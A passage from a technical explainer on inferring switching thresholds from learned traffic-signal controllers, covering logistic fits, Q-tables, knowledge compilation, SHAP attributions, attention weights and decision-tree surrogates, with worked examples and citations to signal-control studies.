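The second chart plots the served queue on the horizontal axis and the waiting queue on the vertical axis. The colour of each cell shows the share of decisions that were switches, and the boundary between the colours is the switching curve. Each cell should show its number of decisions. Cells with no decisions should stay blank, because filling them with zeros would make them look like consistent "keep" decisions.

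With *g* and *w* for the served and waiting queues in cars, the same fit extends to both:

P(switch) = 1/(1 + exp(−(c + u·g + v·w)))

The boundary is the straight line where c + u·g + v·w = 0. If u is close to zero, only the waiting queue matters, and if v is close to zero, only the served queue does. If c is close to zero while u is negative and v is positive, the controller follows a ratio rule with β = −v/u. No straight line can represent the policy that Hofri and Ross proved best for two queues. That policy switches only on the chart's left edge.

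The fitted numbers may be wrong even when the line on the chart looks clear. Several different rules often fit a log of ordinary traffic about equally well, and telling them apart requires experiments that change one input at a time.

### Overshoot and missing records

Averaging the queue lengths at which the light changed overestimates a sharp threshold, even with decisions every 5 seconds. If the threshold is ten cars and a platoon brings a car every two seconds, a queue of nine at one decision can be twelve at the next, so the controller switches at 60% occupancy although its threshold is 50%. A long minimum green also raises the average. Measuring the queue when the other road turns green raises it further, because cars keep arriving during the yellow and all-red.

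A gradual boundary produces an error in the other direction. The 400 switches in the table happened at an average of 9.85 cars, close to the true 10. If the controller decided twice as often with the same probabilities, it would get two chances to switch at each queue length, and the average would drop to about 9.1 even though the rule had not changed.

The share of switches avoids both errors because it compares switches with keeps at the same occupancy. In the platoon example, the log contains a keep at nine and a switch at twelve, so the threshold lies between them. Other red periods will supply decisions at ten and eleven if arrivals vary. If simulated traffic is perfectly regular, decisions may occur at the same queue lengths in every cycle, and the threshold can't be located more precisely.

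The second, less obvious trap is that a controller that switches at its threshold keeps the queue from growing much past it, so the log contains few or no decisions for longer queues. The table has 257 decisions at ten cars, three at thirteen and none beyond that. The fitted curve extends to a full lane and puts the probability of switching there at almost 100%, but no recorded decisions support that estimate. If the controller would keep the main road green with 18 cars waiting, perhaps because training rarely produced such a queue, this log would not show it.

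The remedy is to start runs from states that the controller would not produce. For two lanes with room for 20 cars each, every combination of queue lengths from 0 to 20 gives 441 starting states per phase, which a simulator can work through quickly. Another way is to suspend the policy for a random time while a queue builds up, then hand control back. This is slower, but it produces natural positions and speeds. A hand-placed queue of 15 stationary cars on a road that has had green for 40 seconds may never have occurred in the network's training. Records from both kinds of run belong in a separate file, because they show how far the rule extends but not how often each part of it matters, which has to be read from the ordinary log.

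### Reading a Q-table

A controller that keeps its Q values in a table seems to need no charts at all. Azfar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning*, chose Q-learning partly for this reason. They trained twelve signals in a simulated town and print one row of a table as an example:

(0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 9, 0, 7, 0, 0) → (51.12, 0.01)

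The first number is the current phase, green for east–west traffic. The 1 means that the minimum green time has passed. The next four numbers count the vehicles approaching on each road (the paper's "occupancy", a third meaning of the term), and the last four count those standing still. So seven cars from the west have stopped, nine from the east are moving, and the other roads are empty. The value of staying in the current phase is 51.12 and the value of changing is 0.01, so the signal stays green. To find a threshold, a reader would compare rows that differ only in the number of cars at red and note where the value of changing becomes larger than the value of staying.

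Azfar and colleagues don't report a threshold, and anyone looking for one in their table would find gaps. If each of the eight counts could take only ten values, a full table would need 100 million rows for every phase, and training reaches a small fraction of them. When the signal reaches a state with no row, it takes no action, and a separate rule forces a change once the phase has lasted more than 60 seconds. A log that doesn't mark these missing rows will show a decision to keep the phase where the controller had no learned values to use.

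The rows that do exist can also be misleading. A value of 0.01 may mean that changing the light is a poor choice, or that the controller hardly ever tried it. Azfar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0071, so if the table started from zero, one early trial with a small reward could leave a value near 0.01. Recording how many times the controller tried each action in each state would show which explanation is right.

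One of their results suggests that neighbouring rows can store different actions. They trained some signals with a reward for short queues. In heavy traffic, the queue at one junction stretched beyond the observed part of the lane, so the signal there kept receiving the same "full" state whatever it did. Under this reward, vehicles waited an average of 400 seconds with exact counts, but 184 seconds with error-prone counts from simulated cameras. Azfar and colleagues explain that miscounts sent the lookup to other rows, where the stored action changed the phase. If a miscount of a car or two can change the action, that part of the table is unlikely to contain a clean threshold.

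### Comparing trained controllers

Most published descriptions of the behaviour neural-network controllers learn are summaries of logs, and some come closer than others to specifying the condition under which the controller switches.

The plainest summary is how often a controller switches. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, define the switch rate as the share of signals that change phase in a given one-second step. They compared three keep/switch controllers: IGRL, which estimates the average return of each action; DGRL, which estimates the whole distribution of returns; and RGLight, which combines the values from both. On a 2×2 grid with 1,800 vehicles per hour, the rates per thousand steps were:

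| Controller | Switch rate (per 1,000) | Average time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| IGRL | 109.4 | 9 seconds |
| RGLight | 58 | 17 seconds |
| DGRL | 30.62 | 33 seconds |

RGLight had the lowest delay. In a video of the simulation, Shi and colleagues saw IGRL's frequent changes lead to shock waves or gridlock, while DGRL changed too slowly and held up heavy traffic to let less busy lanes advance. This fits the trade-off between lost time and waiting. But a timer that changed the light every 17 seconds would have the same switch rate as RGLight, so the rate can't be used to tell which queue, if any, triggers a change.

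*Policy Analysis of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Reinforcement Learning* (Genders and Razavi, 2020) compares two learned controllers with one that uses Webster timing. F. V. Webster's 1958 formula sets the signal cycle length to (1.5L + 5)/(1 − Y) seconds, where L is the lost time per cycle in seconds and Y is the sum, over the phases, of the busiest lane's arrival rate divided by its discharge rate. In the earlier example of a main road and a side road, L is 10 seconds and Y is 0.5, so the cycle is 40 seconds.

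The learned controllers showed more red and yellow than the Webster controller and still produced shorter queues, less stopped time and shorter journeys. They also left out many of the usual phases, notably the protected turns, in which turning cars get green while oncoming traffic has red. Genders and Razavi's earlier learned controller cut average delay by up to 40% compared with actuated control but slightly increased it for left-turning cars, which they attributed to the reward. The first step in looking for thresholds is therefore to count how often each phase occurs, because a phase that the controller never chooses has no threshold in the log, however long its queue.

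Green durations are a little more informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2019) plots them for a fixed-time, an actuated and a learned controller. The actuated controller mostly ended its greens at the 10-second minimum. The learned controller, which had no maximum green time, extended the west–east green 35 seconds beyond the recommended limit of 50. The researchers credit this extension with keeping west–east traffic moving. However, a duration alone doesn't show what ended the green.

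Wei and colleagues drew the phase changes on the same time axis as the arrivals for three periods of one Monday in August 2016, using camera data from a junction in Jinan, China. At noon and late at night, when the west–east road was the busier one, its green usually ended because cars were waiting on the other road. Around three in the morning, when the west–east road was the quieter one, its green usually ended without that trigger. This fits a controller that holds the main road's green until a side queue forms. However, this interpretation comes from reading a chart by eye, and Wei and colleagues don't say how many waiting cars it took to end the green. Their reward also subtracts 5 for a phase change and 0.25 for each queued car, so one change lowers the reward by as much as 20 queued cars do at a single decision. This penalty may explain more of the controller's delay in switching than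 lost time does.

The closest description of a waiting-lane rule comes from *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a tool for browsing logs. *MARLens* recorded four signals on a 2×2 grid during training and testing, and showed their phases, queues and rewards in linked displays with a replay of the traffic. It also fits decision trees and ranks the inputs by importance. One of the six specialists who tried it studied a signal while the north–south road carried 1,800 vehicles per hour and the west–east road 600, and found that the signal kept north–south green until west–east queues had built up. Another compared the behaviour to ordinary priority control, in which the main road stays green "until there are too many vehicles waiting in the side road".

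Neither specialist gave a number for "too many". They could have estimated one from the logs, which contain the queue on every lane, the phase and the action at each 10-second decision. At 600 vehicles per hour, between one and two cars arrive between decisions, so even a modest log should be enough to locate the threshold to within about two cars. The reward here also includes a switching penalty equal to two queued cars.

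The displays helped diagnose a failure in training episode 17. The measure of lost speed was the best of the whole run, but the phase display showed two of the four signals holding west–east green for the entire episode. Traffic on that road flowed freely and improved the average, while the north–south road jammed. The reward was below its best level, which gave some warning but did not show what had gone wrong.

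Zhang and colleagues also asked ten traffic-engineering students (twelve in another passage of the paper) to complete three tasks with the tool and rate it from 1 to 7. The students gave their ratings after a guided demonstration, and the average for every question was above 5.7. The study did not check whether the students explained the signals correctly or compare the tool with simpler plots, so the ratings are evidence that people like working this way, but little more.

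### Asking a log when the controller would act

A chart shows two inputs at a time, and many controllers have dozens. *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues, 2020) turns a log into a logical formula that can be used to answer questions such as when the controller would choose a given phase.

Their junction has four approaches, each with a straight-ahead and a left-turning movement. The controller picks one of four phases for 10 seconds at a time: north–south straight (NS), north–south left (NSL), east–west straight (EW) or east–west left (EWL). The researchers divided each of the eight movements into ten cells, with the first covering the 7 metres nearest the junction. The controller's only input from each cell is whether it contains at least one vehicle. They trained seven controllers, called agents, and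 numbered each by how many cells of every movement it receives. Agent 1 receives only the first cell, Agent 7 the first seven and Agent 10 all ten. They then recorded 100 simulations of each agent.

Agent 7 has 56 yes/no inputs and so about 72 quadrillion possible states, far too many for a table. Knowledge compilation stores the recorded states compactly. Each row of the log becomes a statement such as "this cell is occupied, that one is empty, and the action is EW". Joining all the statements with "or" gives one enormous formula, which standard software converts into a network of "and" and "or" nodes called a d-DNNF. The parts under an "and" never share an input, and the alternatives under an "or" can never be true together, so a program can count all the cases that satisfy the formula by multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or". To analyze a particular situation, the program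 fixes the relevant inputs, simplifies the network and counts again.

Suppose a toy controller with two cells, north and east, chooses EW when the east cell is occupied and NS otherwise, regardless of the north cell. The log has four states, but the formula needs only two branches, each covering two states. The controller chooses EW in two of the four states, or 50%. If we keep only the two states where the east cell is occupied, it chooses EW in both, or 100%.

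Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues put these questions to Agent 7:

| Question | NS | NSL | EW | EWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 33.6% | 13.7% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
| Vehicle in the first east straight-ahead cell | 21.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 8.0% |

A car at the east stop line raises the share of EW by about half and nearly halves the share of EWL. The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate where vehicles are when the controller chooses a given phase. When Agent 1 chooses NS, vehicles are very likely to be present on the north and south straight-ahead movements and less likely elsewhere. These results matched the researchers' expectations, which is reassuring about the controller but a weak test of the method, because nobody had deliberately given the controller an unusual rule for the method to detect.

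As the researchers describe them, the percentages count each distinct state once, however often it occurred. The 37.3% is therefore a share of distinct recorded states, and the share of time with an EW green could be quite different. The method also assumes that the controller always does the same thing in the same state. Another query, to Agent 1, put a car in the east straight-ahead cell, left the east left-turn cell unspecified and set all the others to empty. The result was 50% EW and 50% EWL. Only two states fit that description, so the controller must choose EW in one and EWL in the other, presumably depending on whether a car is waiting to turn.

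In training, Agents 2 and 3 performed worse than Agent 1, even though they receive all the information it does and more. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues suspect that an occupied cell a little way back is ambiguous, because the vehicle in it may be queuing or just passing through. Agents with a longer view can tell the difference from the cells further up the road. This explanation is plausible, but with only one trained controller for each length of view, luck in training could also explain the ranking. Training each agent from several random seeds would show whether Agents 2 and 3 consistently perform worse.

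Inputs that record only whether each cell contains a vehicle cannot reveal an occupancy threshold. A 40-metre cell gives the same "yes" for one car as for six, so the controller cannot react to the difference, and it does not appear in the log. Such a controller can learn at most a rule about position, such as switching once there is a vehicle in the fourth cell.

If a controller receives occupancies as numbers, someone must first turn them into yes/no statements such as "the waiting lane is at least 50% full". If the controller's threshold is 40%, the formula will show that it always switches at or above 50% and sometimes switches below. The switches below 50% could be due to a threshold at 40% or to some other input. Statements at every 10% would narrow down the cause, but they would also add inputs and make the formula larger. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues leave the choice of these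 cut-off points to future work and call the task very complex.

For a single suspected threshold, the logistic fit gives a sensible cut-off, τ. With the statement "occupancy is above τ" in the formula, the compiled log can list the states in which occupancy was above τ but the controller kept the green. The next step is to investigate what those states have in common.

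## Measuring which inputs drive a decision

Charting a controller's decisions requires choosing two inputs to plot, and a controller with twenty inputs has 190 possible pairs. Importance measures help by estimating how much each input affects the action. One of them, SHAP, can also show where an input's effect jumps.

The simplest measure is permutation. The analyst shuffles one input among the rows of the log, runs the network on the altered rows and counts how many actions change. Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline in *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model*, which studies a NASA model that recommends which runways an airport should use. Permutation gives each input one number for the whole log, so it can't explain why the light changed at a particular moment. SHAP can at least estimate how much each input contributed to a single decision.

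### How SHAP divides the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied them to a model's inputs under the name SHAP. The amount divided among the inputs is the gap between the model's output in one state and its average output over a set of other states, called the background.

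The calculation starts from that average, the base value. It then fixes one input at its actual value, lets the others vary as they do in the background, and averages the output again. The change is that input's credit. It fixes a second input, credits it with the next change, and continues until every input has its actual value. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders:

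φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input *i*, and M is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of inputs that excludes *i*, and v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S are fixed. The fraction is the share of orderings of the M inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions and the base value must sum to the model's output, and a missing input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. This result determines how to divide the credit once v(S) is known, but not how to fill in the inputs outside S.

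Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, uses only a sample of them. As Ebensperger and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the inputs outside each group with values from background states, runs the network, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, whose coefficients are the attributions. The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any controller.

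### A rule with a known answer

Suppose a controller switches if the served lane is empty and at least five vehicles wait at red. The served lane is empty in 25% of background states, five or more vehicles wait in 40%, and the two conditions are independent. If a switch counts as 1 and a keep as 0, the base value is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.1.

When both conditions hold, the output is 1. Fixing the served lane first raises the average output from 0.1 to 0.4, and then fixing the waiting lane raises it to 1. In the other order, fixing the waiting lane raises it from 0.1 to 0.25, and then fixing the served lane raises it to 1. Each lane's credit is its average contribution over the two orders. The served lane contributes 0.3 or 0.75, so its credit is 0.525. The waiting lane contributes 0.6 or 0.15, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.9, the difference between the output of 1 and its average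 of 0.1.

Neither number shows that the threshold is five. If nine vehicles were waiting, every average in the calculation would be the same, and so would the attributions. A controller that required twelve vehicles would also produce the same attributions if 40% of its background states had twelve or more.

The attributions also don't reveal whether a rule requires both conditions to hold together. Suppose another controller starts with a score of −0.325 and adds 0.7 if the served lane is empty and 0.625 if at least five vehicles wait. In this state its score is 1, its average score is 0.1, and its attributions are again 0.525 and 0.375, even though it adds a fixed amount for each condition regardless of the other.

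The attributions also depend on the background. If the analyst takes it from the rush hour, when five or more vehicles wait in 80% of states, the served lane's attribution rises to 0.675 and the waiting lane's falls to 0.125, even though the controller and the state are the same as before. Attributions from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used similar background traffic.

### Looking for a step

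More of the rule becomes visible when the analyst computes attributions for many states, a use that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes for whole episodes. For the original rule and background there are only four cases:

| Served lane | Vehicles waiting | Output | Served-lane attribution | Waiting-lane attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5 or more | 1 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
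| Empty | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0.150 | −0.250 |
| Not empty | 5 or more | 0 | −0.175 | 0.075 |
| Not empty | 0 to 4 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.050 |

A common summary averages the absolute attributions, which gives 0.15 for the served lane and 0.12 for the waiting lane. In the permutation method, shuffling the served-lane input changes 15% of the actions, and shuffling the waiting-lane input changes 12%. Both methods rank the served lane slightly higher, but neither ranking reveals a threshold.

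A dependence plot shows the variation between states that the averages hide. Each point is one state, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. For the waiting lane, the attribution jumps between four and five vehicles, which is the threshold. The points also form two bands, with a jump of 0.625 when the served lane is empty and only 0.125 when it is not. For the controller that adds up a score, the jump would be 0.625 in both cases, so the unequal jumps show that the waiting lane's effect depends on whether the served lane is empty.

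The lower band is easy to misread. It shows states with cars still in the served lane, where this controller never switches, however many vehicles wait. The attribution still jumps because half the feature orderings fix the waiting-lane count while the served-lane count is still varying. A step in a dependence plot means that the input matters somewhere in the background data, not necessarily in the state plotted.

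Attributions also depend on which output the analyst explains. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library, applies SHAP to the Q value of one fixed action. For a threshold rule, this can give an attribution the wrong sign. Suppose each extra car at red lowers the value of keeping the current phase by 30 and the value of switching by 25, because more cars mean more waiting whatever the light does. Explaining the value of switching alone gives a long red queue a negative attribution, although the queue favours switching. Explaining the difference D = Q(s, switch) − Q(s, keep) corrects the sign, since each car raises D by 5.

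However, D usually rises gradually, so its dependence plot has no step. Suppose D rises by 5 per car and reaches zero at four cars, and the background average is two cars. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear function, an attribution is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the background average. The attribution here is therefore 5 × (cars − 2). The threshold is at four cars, where the attribution of 10 cancels the base value of −10, but a reader could easily mistake it for two cars, where the attribution crosses zero. Explaining the 0/1 action avoids this confusion and is the better choice for locating a switch point.

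Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the method to a similar use outside traffic in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, which studied a learned controller for industrial air compressors. They plotted attributions against raw input values to see whether each relationship was linear, levelled off or changed direction. To see the points at which compressors turn on, they used a separate test in which they set the inputs by hand. System pressure and the demand forecast dominated the controller's decisions.

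### When one lane fills as the other drains

The two lanes in the worked example were independent, but at a real signal the waiting lane fills while the served lane drains. When inputs are dependent like this, there are two defensible ways to vary the inputs outside S when computing SHAP values.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, in which the unfixed inputs take values that normally accompany the fixed ones. Suppose a controller switches whenever the served lane is empty and ignores the waiting lane. In the background data, the served lane is empty in 10% of states with three vehicles waiting, 50% of states with five, 90% of states with seven, and 40% of states overall. The waiting lane's attribution is −0.15 at three vehicles, 0.05 at five and 0.25 at seven. A plot of attribution against vehicles waiting therefore slopes upwards, even though the controller doesn't use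 that input. The served lane's step is also blurred, because an empty served lane gets 0.75 when three vehicles wait and only 0.35 when seven do.

To simplify the calculation, Lundberg and Lee also allow an approximation that treats the inputs as independent, and Kernel SHAP commonly uses it. In the same example, the waiting lane now correctly gets zero and an empty served lane always gets 0.6. However, the method also runs the network on combinations of inputs that rarely occur in traffic, such as two full lanes just after a long green. The network's outputs for these combinations may be arbitrary, and they can scatter the points around a step that is sharp in ordinary traffic.

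The independent version is more useful for finding what the network responds to, but its plots need checking against the network's actions in states that occur. Another option is to treat closely related inputs, such as three lanes of one approach, as a single input. If the analyst instead combines them after the calculation, he or she should add their attributions. Ebensperger and colleagues averaged the attributions, so a group of six hourly inputs appears with a sixth of its total. At a junction, averaging would make a three-lane approach look a third as important as it is.

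### What signal studies have found

In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) studied a signalised roundabout with 11 phases, using real traffic data. The circulating lanes have signals as well as the entries, so the reason for a given phase is harder to guess than at a crossroads. The researchers trained a policy-gradient controller, which adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. They compared its preferred phases with the actual traffic, then used SHAP to estimate how the state of each road detector affected the choice of phase.

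Rizzo and colleagues concluded that SHAP gave meaningful explanations in terms of traffic volumes and lane occupancy. Such explanations help check that a controller responds to the right detectors, but they don't locate a threshold. Eleven phases form 55 pairs, and each pair could have its own boundary. An attribution for the chosen phase doesn't identify which other phase was nearly chosen.

In *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021) combined SHAP with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q values. They computed the effect of each input on each action separately. Compared with fixed-time signals, their controller improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87%. These figures are evidence that the controller worked, but they don't measure whether its explanations were right.

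In 2022, Schreiber, Alegre, Bazzan and Ramos studied how the choice of function approximator, the formula or network that estimates the values, affects explanation. Their code is in ramos-ai's *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*. The paper's title pairs "explainability" with "expressiveness", and a keep/switch controller shows the tension between them. If each Q value is a weighted sum of the queues, D is one too. An engineer can then read the weights, and SHAP adds only the comparison with the background average. But the switching curve must be a straight line, so the controller could not learn to switch when the served lane has two cars or fewer or the waiting lane has ten or more, because that boundary has a corner. A neural network can learn the corner, but its weights are much harder to read.

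More recent work tends to apply SHAP to a readable model that imitates the controller. In *Co-optimization and interpretability of intelligent-traditional signal control based on spatiotemporal pressure perception*, Xiong, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied a learned signal surrounded by four junctions running MaxPressure. They trained one controller with a reward that weighted its queues according to conditions at the neighbouring junctions, and another without that weighting. They ran each controller ten times, fitted a large set of decision trees to imitate its choices, and applied SHAP to the trees.

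Features describing the neighbours accounted for 19.48% of the first controller's decisions and 14.39% of the second's. The two controllers' rewards differed in how they treated neighbours, and the gap is in the expected direction, which is modest evidence that the method works. However, the comparison covers only two controllers, and two trained with the same reward might also differ by five percentage points. The percentages also describe the imitation of the network, so their accuracy depends on how closely the imitation matches the network.

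For the second controller, the most important features included queue length (0.2965) and pressure (0.2234). Pressure is the incoming queue minus the outgoing queue, so the two features are nearly equal when the exits are clear. How SHAP divides importance between them may then depend more on the fitted trees than on the controller's behavior. A threshold at eight queued cars could appear as a full step in either feature or as a half-size step in each.

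*ReShap* (2026) describes a general method for controllers with many inputs and actions. It computes SHAP attributions for every state the controller visits, and fits decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to the same states. This combination suits a suspected threshold, because SHAP can suggest which inputs to use and the logistic regression can estimate the switch point. SHAP still covers only one moment at a time. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) addresses this limit by simulating what follows each action.

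### Attention weights

Some controllers produce importance weights of their own as they run. Their networks contain attention, a step that combines information from several lanes in proportions that change with the traffic. The network first turns each lane's observations into a list of numbers and calculates a score eᵢ for that lane. It then converts the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

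wᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σ exp(eⱼ)

The output is Σ wᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a second list of numbers calculated from lane *i*. *AttendLight* (2020), which describes an early signal controller of this kind, calls the wᵢ "importance weights".

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a PPO controller built around attention. The controller treats each lane and the timing of the phases as separate items. It applies cross-attention, in which items of one kind weight items of another, and then self-attention, in which items of the same kind weight each other. This produces a table linking phases to the traffic and queues on particular approaches. A separate filter blocks phase changes that would break the timing or safety rules.

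In simulation, the controller had lower delays than the methods Kwesiga and colleagues compared it with. They also report that its attention weights "align precisely with established traffic engineering principles", because the trained weights resemble what an engineer would expect. This resemblance is some evidence for the claim, since training rewarded the controller for its traffic results and not for sensible-looking weights. But the network's design already includes the layout of the junction, which may explain part of the agreement. A stricter check would be to write down in advance which lanes should get the most weight in which states, and then count how often they do.

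Even with perfect agreement, the weights might not show what caused a decision. Suppose one lane has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first contributes 0.09 to the output and the second 0.5, so the lane with the smaller weight matters more. Later layers may also ignore part of the output. After a round of self-attention, the item for one lane also contains information about the others, so its weight no longer applies to that lane alone.

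The weights also make thresholds hard to detect because they add up to 1, so they show only how lanes compare. If four lanes have identical observations and are treated identically, each gets a weight of 0.25, whether they hold two cars each or twelve. The controller could keep the current phase at two cars per lane and switch at twelve without any change in the weights.

However, attention weights, unlike SHAP values, are part of the calculation that produces the action. If a lane's weight is close to zero, very little of its information can pass through the attention step. The weights can therefore help an engineer notice that a controller is neglecting a lane, even if they don't fully explain its choice. *A Structurally Interpretable Hybrid Multi-Head TD3 Framework* (2026), another signal-control study, claims only that attention provides "diagnostic insight into the decision process".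 In that controller, attention combines several parts of the network, each designed for a particular behaviour.

An experiment could test whether a given controller's weights show which lanes drive its decisions. The analyst sets one lane's weight to zero, rescales the rest so that they still add up to 1, and records how much the probability of switching changes. The analyst repeats this for every lane in many states, then checks whether the lanes with large weights produce the large changes. If they don't, the weights are a poor guide to the decision. Retraining the controller with equal, fixed weights would instead test whether it needs adjustable weights to perform well.

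A variant of the experiment can be used to study a threshold. Suppose the controller keeps the phase when four cars are waiting and switches when there are five, with everything else the same. The analyst saves the attention weights from the four-car state and runs the network on the five-car state with those weights in place. If the controller still switches, the fifth car had its effect through the lane values or some other path, and a display of the weights would not have shown it. If the controller now keeps the phase, the change in the weights was necessary for the switch.

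## Fitting a decision tree to the controller

A surrogate is a readable model fitted to imitate the trained policy. Unlike an importance measure, which can show that the waiting queue matters, a surrogate produces a rule that a person could follow by hand. Decision trees are the most common kind of surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 34 works on surrogates for learned policies, and 17 of them use decision trees.

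### How a tree finds a cutoff

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, called splits. *MAVIPER* (2022), which applies such trees to systems with several learned controllers, describes each split as a comparison of one input with a cutoff value. Each split is therefore a possible threshold on a named input, such as "waiting queue ≤ 9.5". Each branch ends in a leaf, which gives an action.

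The standard fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every input and every cutoff and keeps the split that leaves the two groups least mixed. It usually measures mixing with the Gini index, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of decisions in a group that chose action *k*. With two actions, the index is 0 if all the decisions agree and 0.5 if they are evenly divided.

The invented log used earlier to estimate a threshold of ten cars has 1,940 free decisions, 400 of them switches, so its Gini index is 0.327. Splitting the decisions at 8.5 cars lowers the average index of the two groups to 0.251, splitting at 9.5 lowers it to 0.237, and splitting at 10.5 lowers it to 0.265. CART therefore splits at 9.5, which is within half a car of the logistic fit's estimate. It then splits each group again in the same way until it reaches a limit on depth or group size.

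The decimal in the cutoff carries no information, because CART places a cutoff midway between neighbouring values in the data. If the log included queues of nine and twelve cars but none in between, the cutoff would be 10.5 wherever the real threshold lay in that gap. A leaf's single prediction also hides how gradual a boundary is. The tree always predicts a switch when ten or more cars are waiting, but the controller switched in only 61% of those decisions in the log.

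### Running the tree and asking the controller again

A tree fitted once to the controller's own log can fail when it runs the signal itself. Suppose it misses a switch at ten cars. The queue may then grow to 15, which never happened in the log, and the tree has no data on what the controller would do there. The remedy is a loop that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 under the name DAgger:

1. Run the trained controller and record each state and action.
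2. Fit a small tree to the record.
3. Let the tree run the signal and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the original controller what it would do in each of those states.
5. Add these answers to the record, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.

DAgger treats all wrong actions alike. VIPER, the 2018 method from which much later work on tree extraction starts, gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, draw states from the record with a probability proportional to

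weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the original controller's expected return from state *s*, and the minimum is the expected return after the worst available action. After several rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. If the controller has no Q values, as with PPO, the log probability of each action replaces them.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a small artificial problem, in which a policy that copies almost all of the original's actions earns no reward because its few mistakes come at the decisive moment, while one that copies far fewer earns nearly the full reward. VIPER produced trees that scored perfectly on Atari Pong (with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels), a simplified Pong and a pole-balancing task. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's.

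The weighting has a drawback when the goal is to find a threshold. A keep/switch controller that always takes the better action has V(s) equal to the larger of its two Q values, so the weight is the size of their difference D, which is zero at the threshold. In the earlier worked example, an empty side road would get a weight of 33 and a side road with two cars a weight of 1.6. A tree with few leaves will therefore lose accuracy first around two cars, where the controller changes its action. It makes sense to collect states with VIPER's loop, then fit both a weighted and an unweighted tree to them and compare the cutoffs.

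A tree also makes some guarantees easy to check. An engineer can find out whether the tree ever holds the main green with more than 15 cars waiting by inspecting only the leaves that choose "keep". Bastani and colleagues used automated checks like this and found a starting position from which their tree lost at simplified Pong. These checks cover only the tree, and the original network may behave differently.

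The loop also does not guarantee a good tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs poorly when no tree can approximate the original policy well.

### Trees taken from trained signals

In *Extracting Decision Tree from Trained Deep Reinforcement Learning in Traffic Signal Control*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a deep Q-network at a simulated junction with four phases and a decision every 5 seconds. They recorded 20 runs and fitted trees with CART and with ID3, an older algorithm that measures mixing by entropy. The CART tree matched the network on 84.25% of held-out decisions and the ID3 tree on 83.32%. When the trees ran the signal, their total rewards were 3.94% and 4.93%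 better than the network's, respectively. A CART tree five levels deep needs 190 parameters, compared with 1,419 for the network.

Zhu and colleagues call their method VIPER, but the procedure they describe fits a tree once to the network's own runs, without relabelling or weighting. The rewards show that a tree can control this junction well while disagreeing with the network on about one decision in six, but they don't show which disagreements matter.

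The tree that Zhu and colleagues print has only three levels. According to the counts in its eight leaves, it matches about 67% of the training decisions. The network chose the east–west left turn in 1,180 of 13,852 decisions, but no leaf of this tree outputs it. An engineer who took the small tree as the controller's rule would conclude that the signal never serves those cars.

Neither version could reveal a queue threshold, because the inputs record only whether each short stretch of road contains a vehicle, as in the knowledge-compilation study. Every split is therefore "≤ 0.5", which tests whether a stretch is empty.

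Xiong and colleagues, whose controller has neighbours that run MaxPressure, used numerical inputs for their tree. They trained it to match a blend of the controller's recorded actions and the action probabilities from the large set of trees described earlier. The probabilities help because they show whether a decision was close or clear. With six levels, the tree reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with about 60% for a tree trained without the probabilities.

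The tree has a split that looks like a learned threshold, at 8.96 queued vehicles on the east–west straight-ahead lanes. Xiong and colleagues smoothed the inputs over time, so an observer at the junction couldn't get this value by counting cars. The tree's decisions also differ from the controller's more than a quarter of the time.

Another split on the same path compares the junction's pressure with its northern neighbour's. The tree gives east–west straight a probability of 0.74 below 3.35 and 0.57 above it, where north–south gets 0.43. A split is a candidate switch point only if the most likely action changes there, so this one does not qualify, because east–west is more likely on both sides.

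### When the rule is a sloping line

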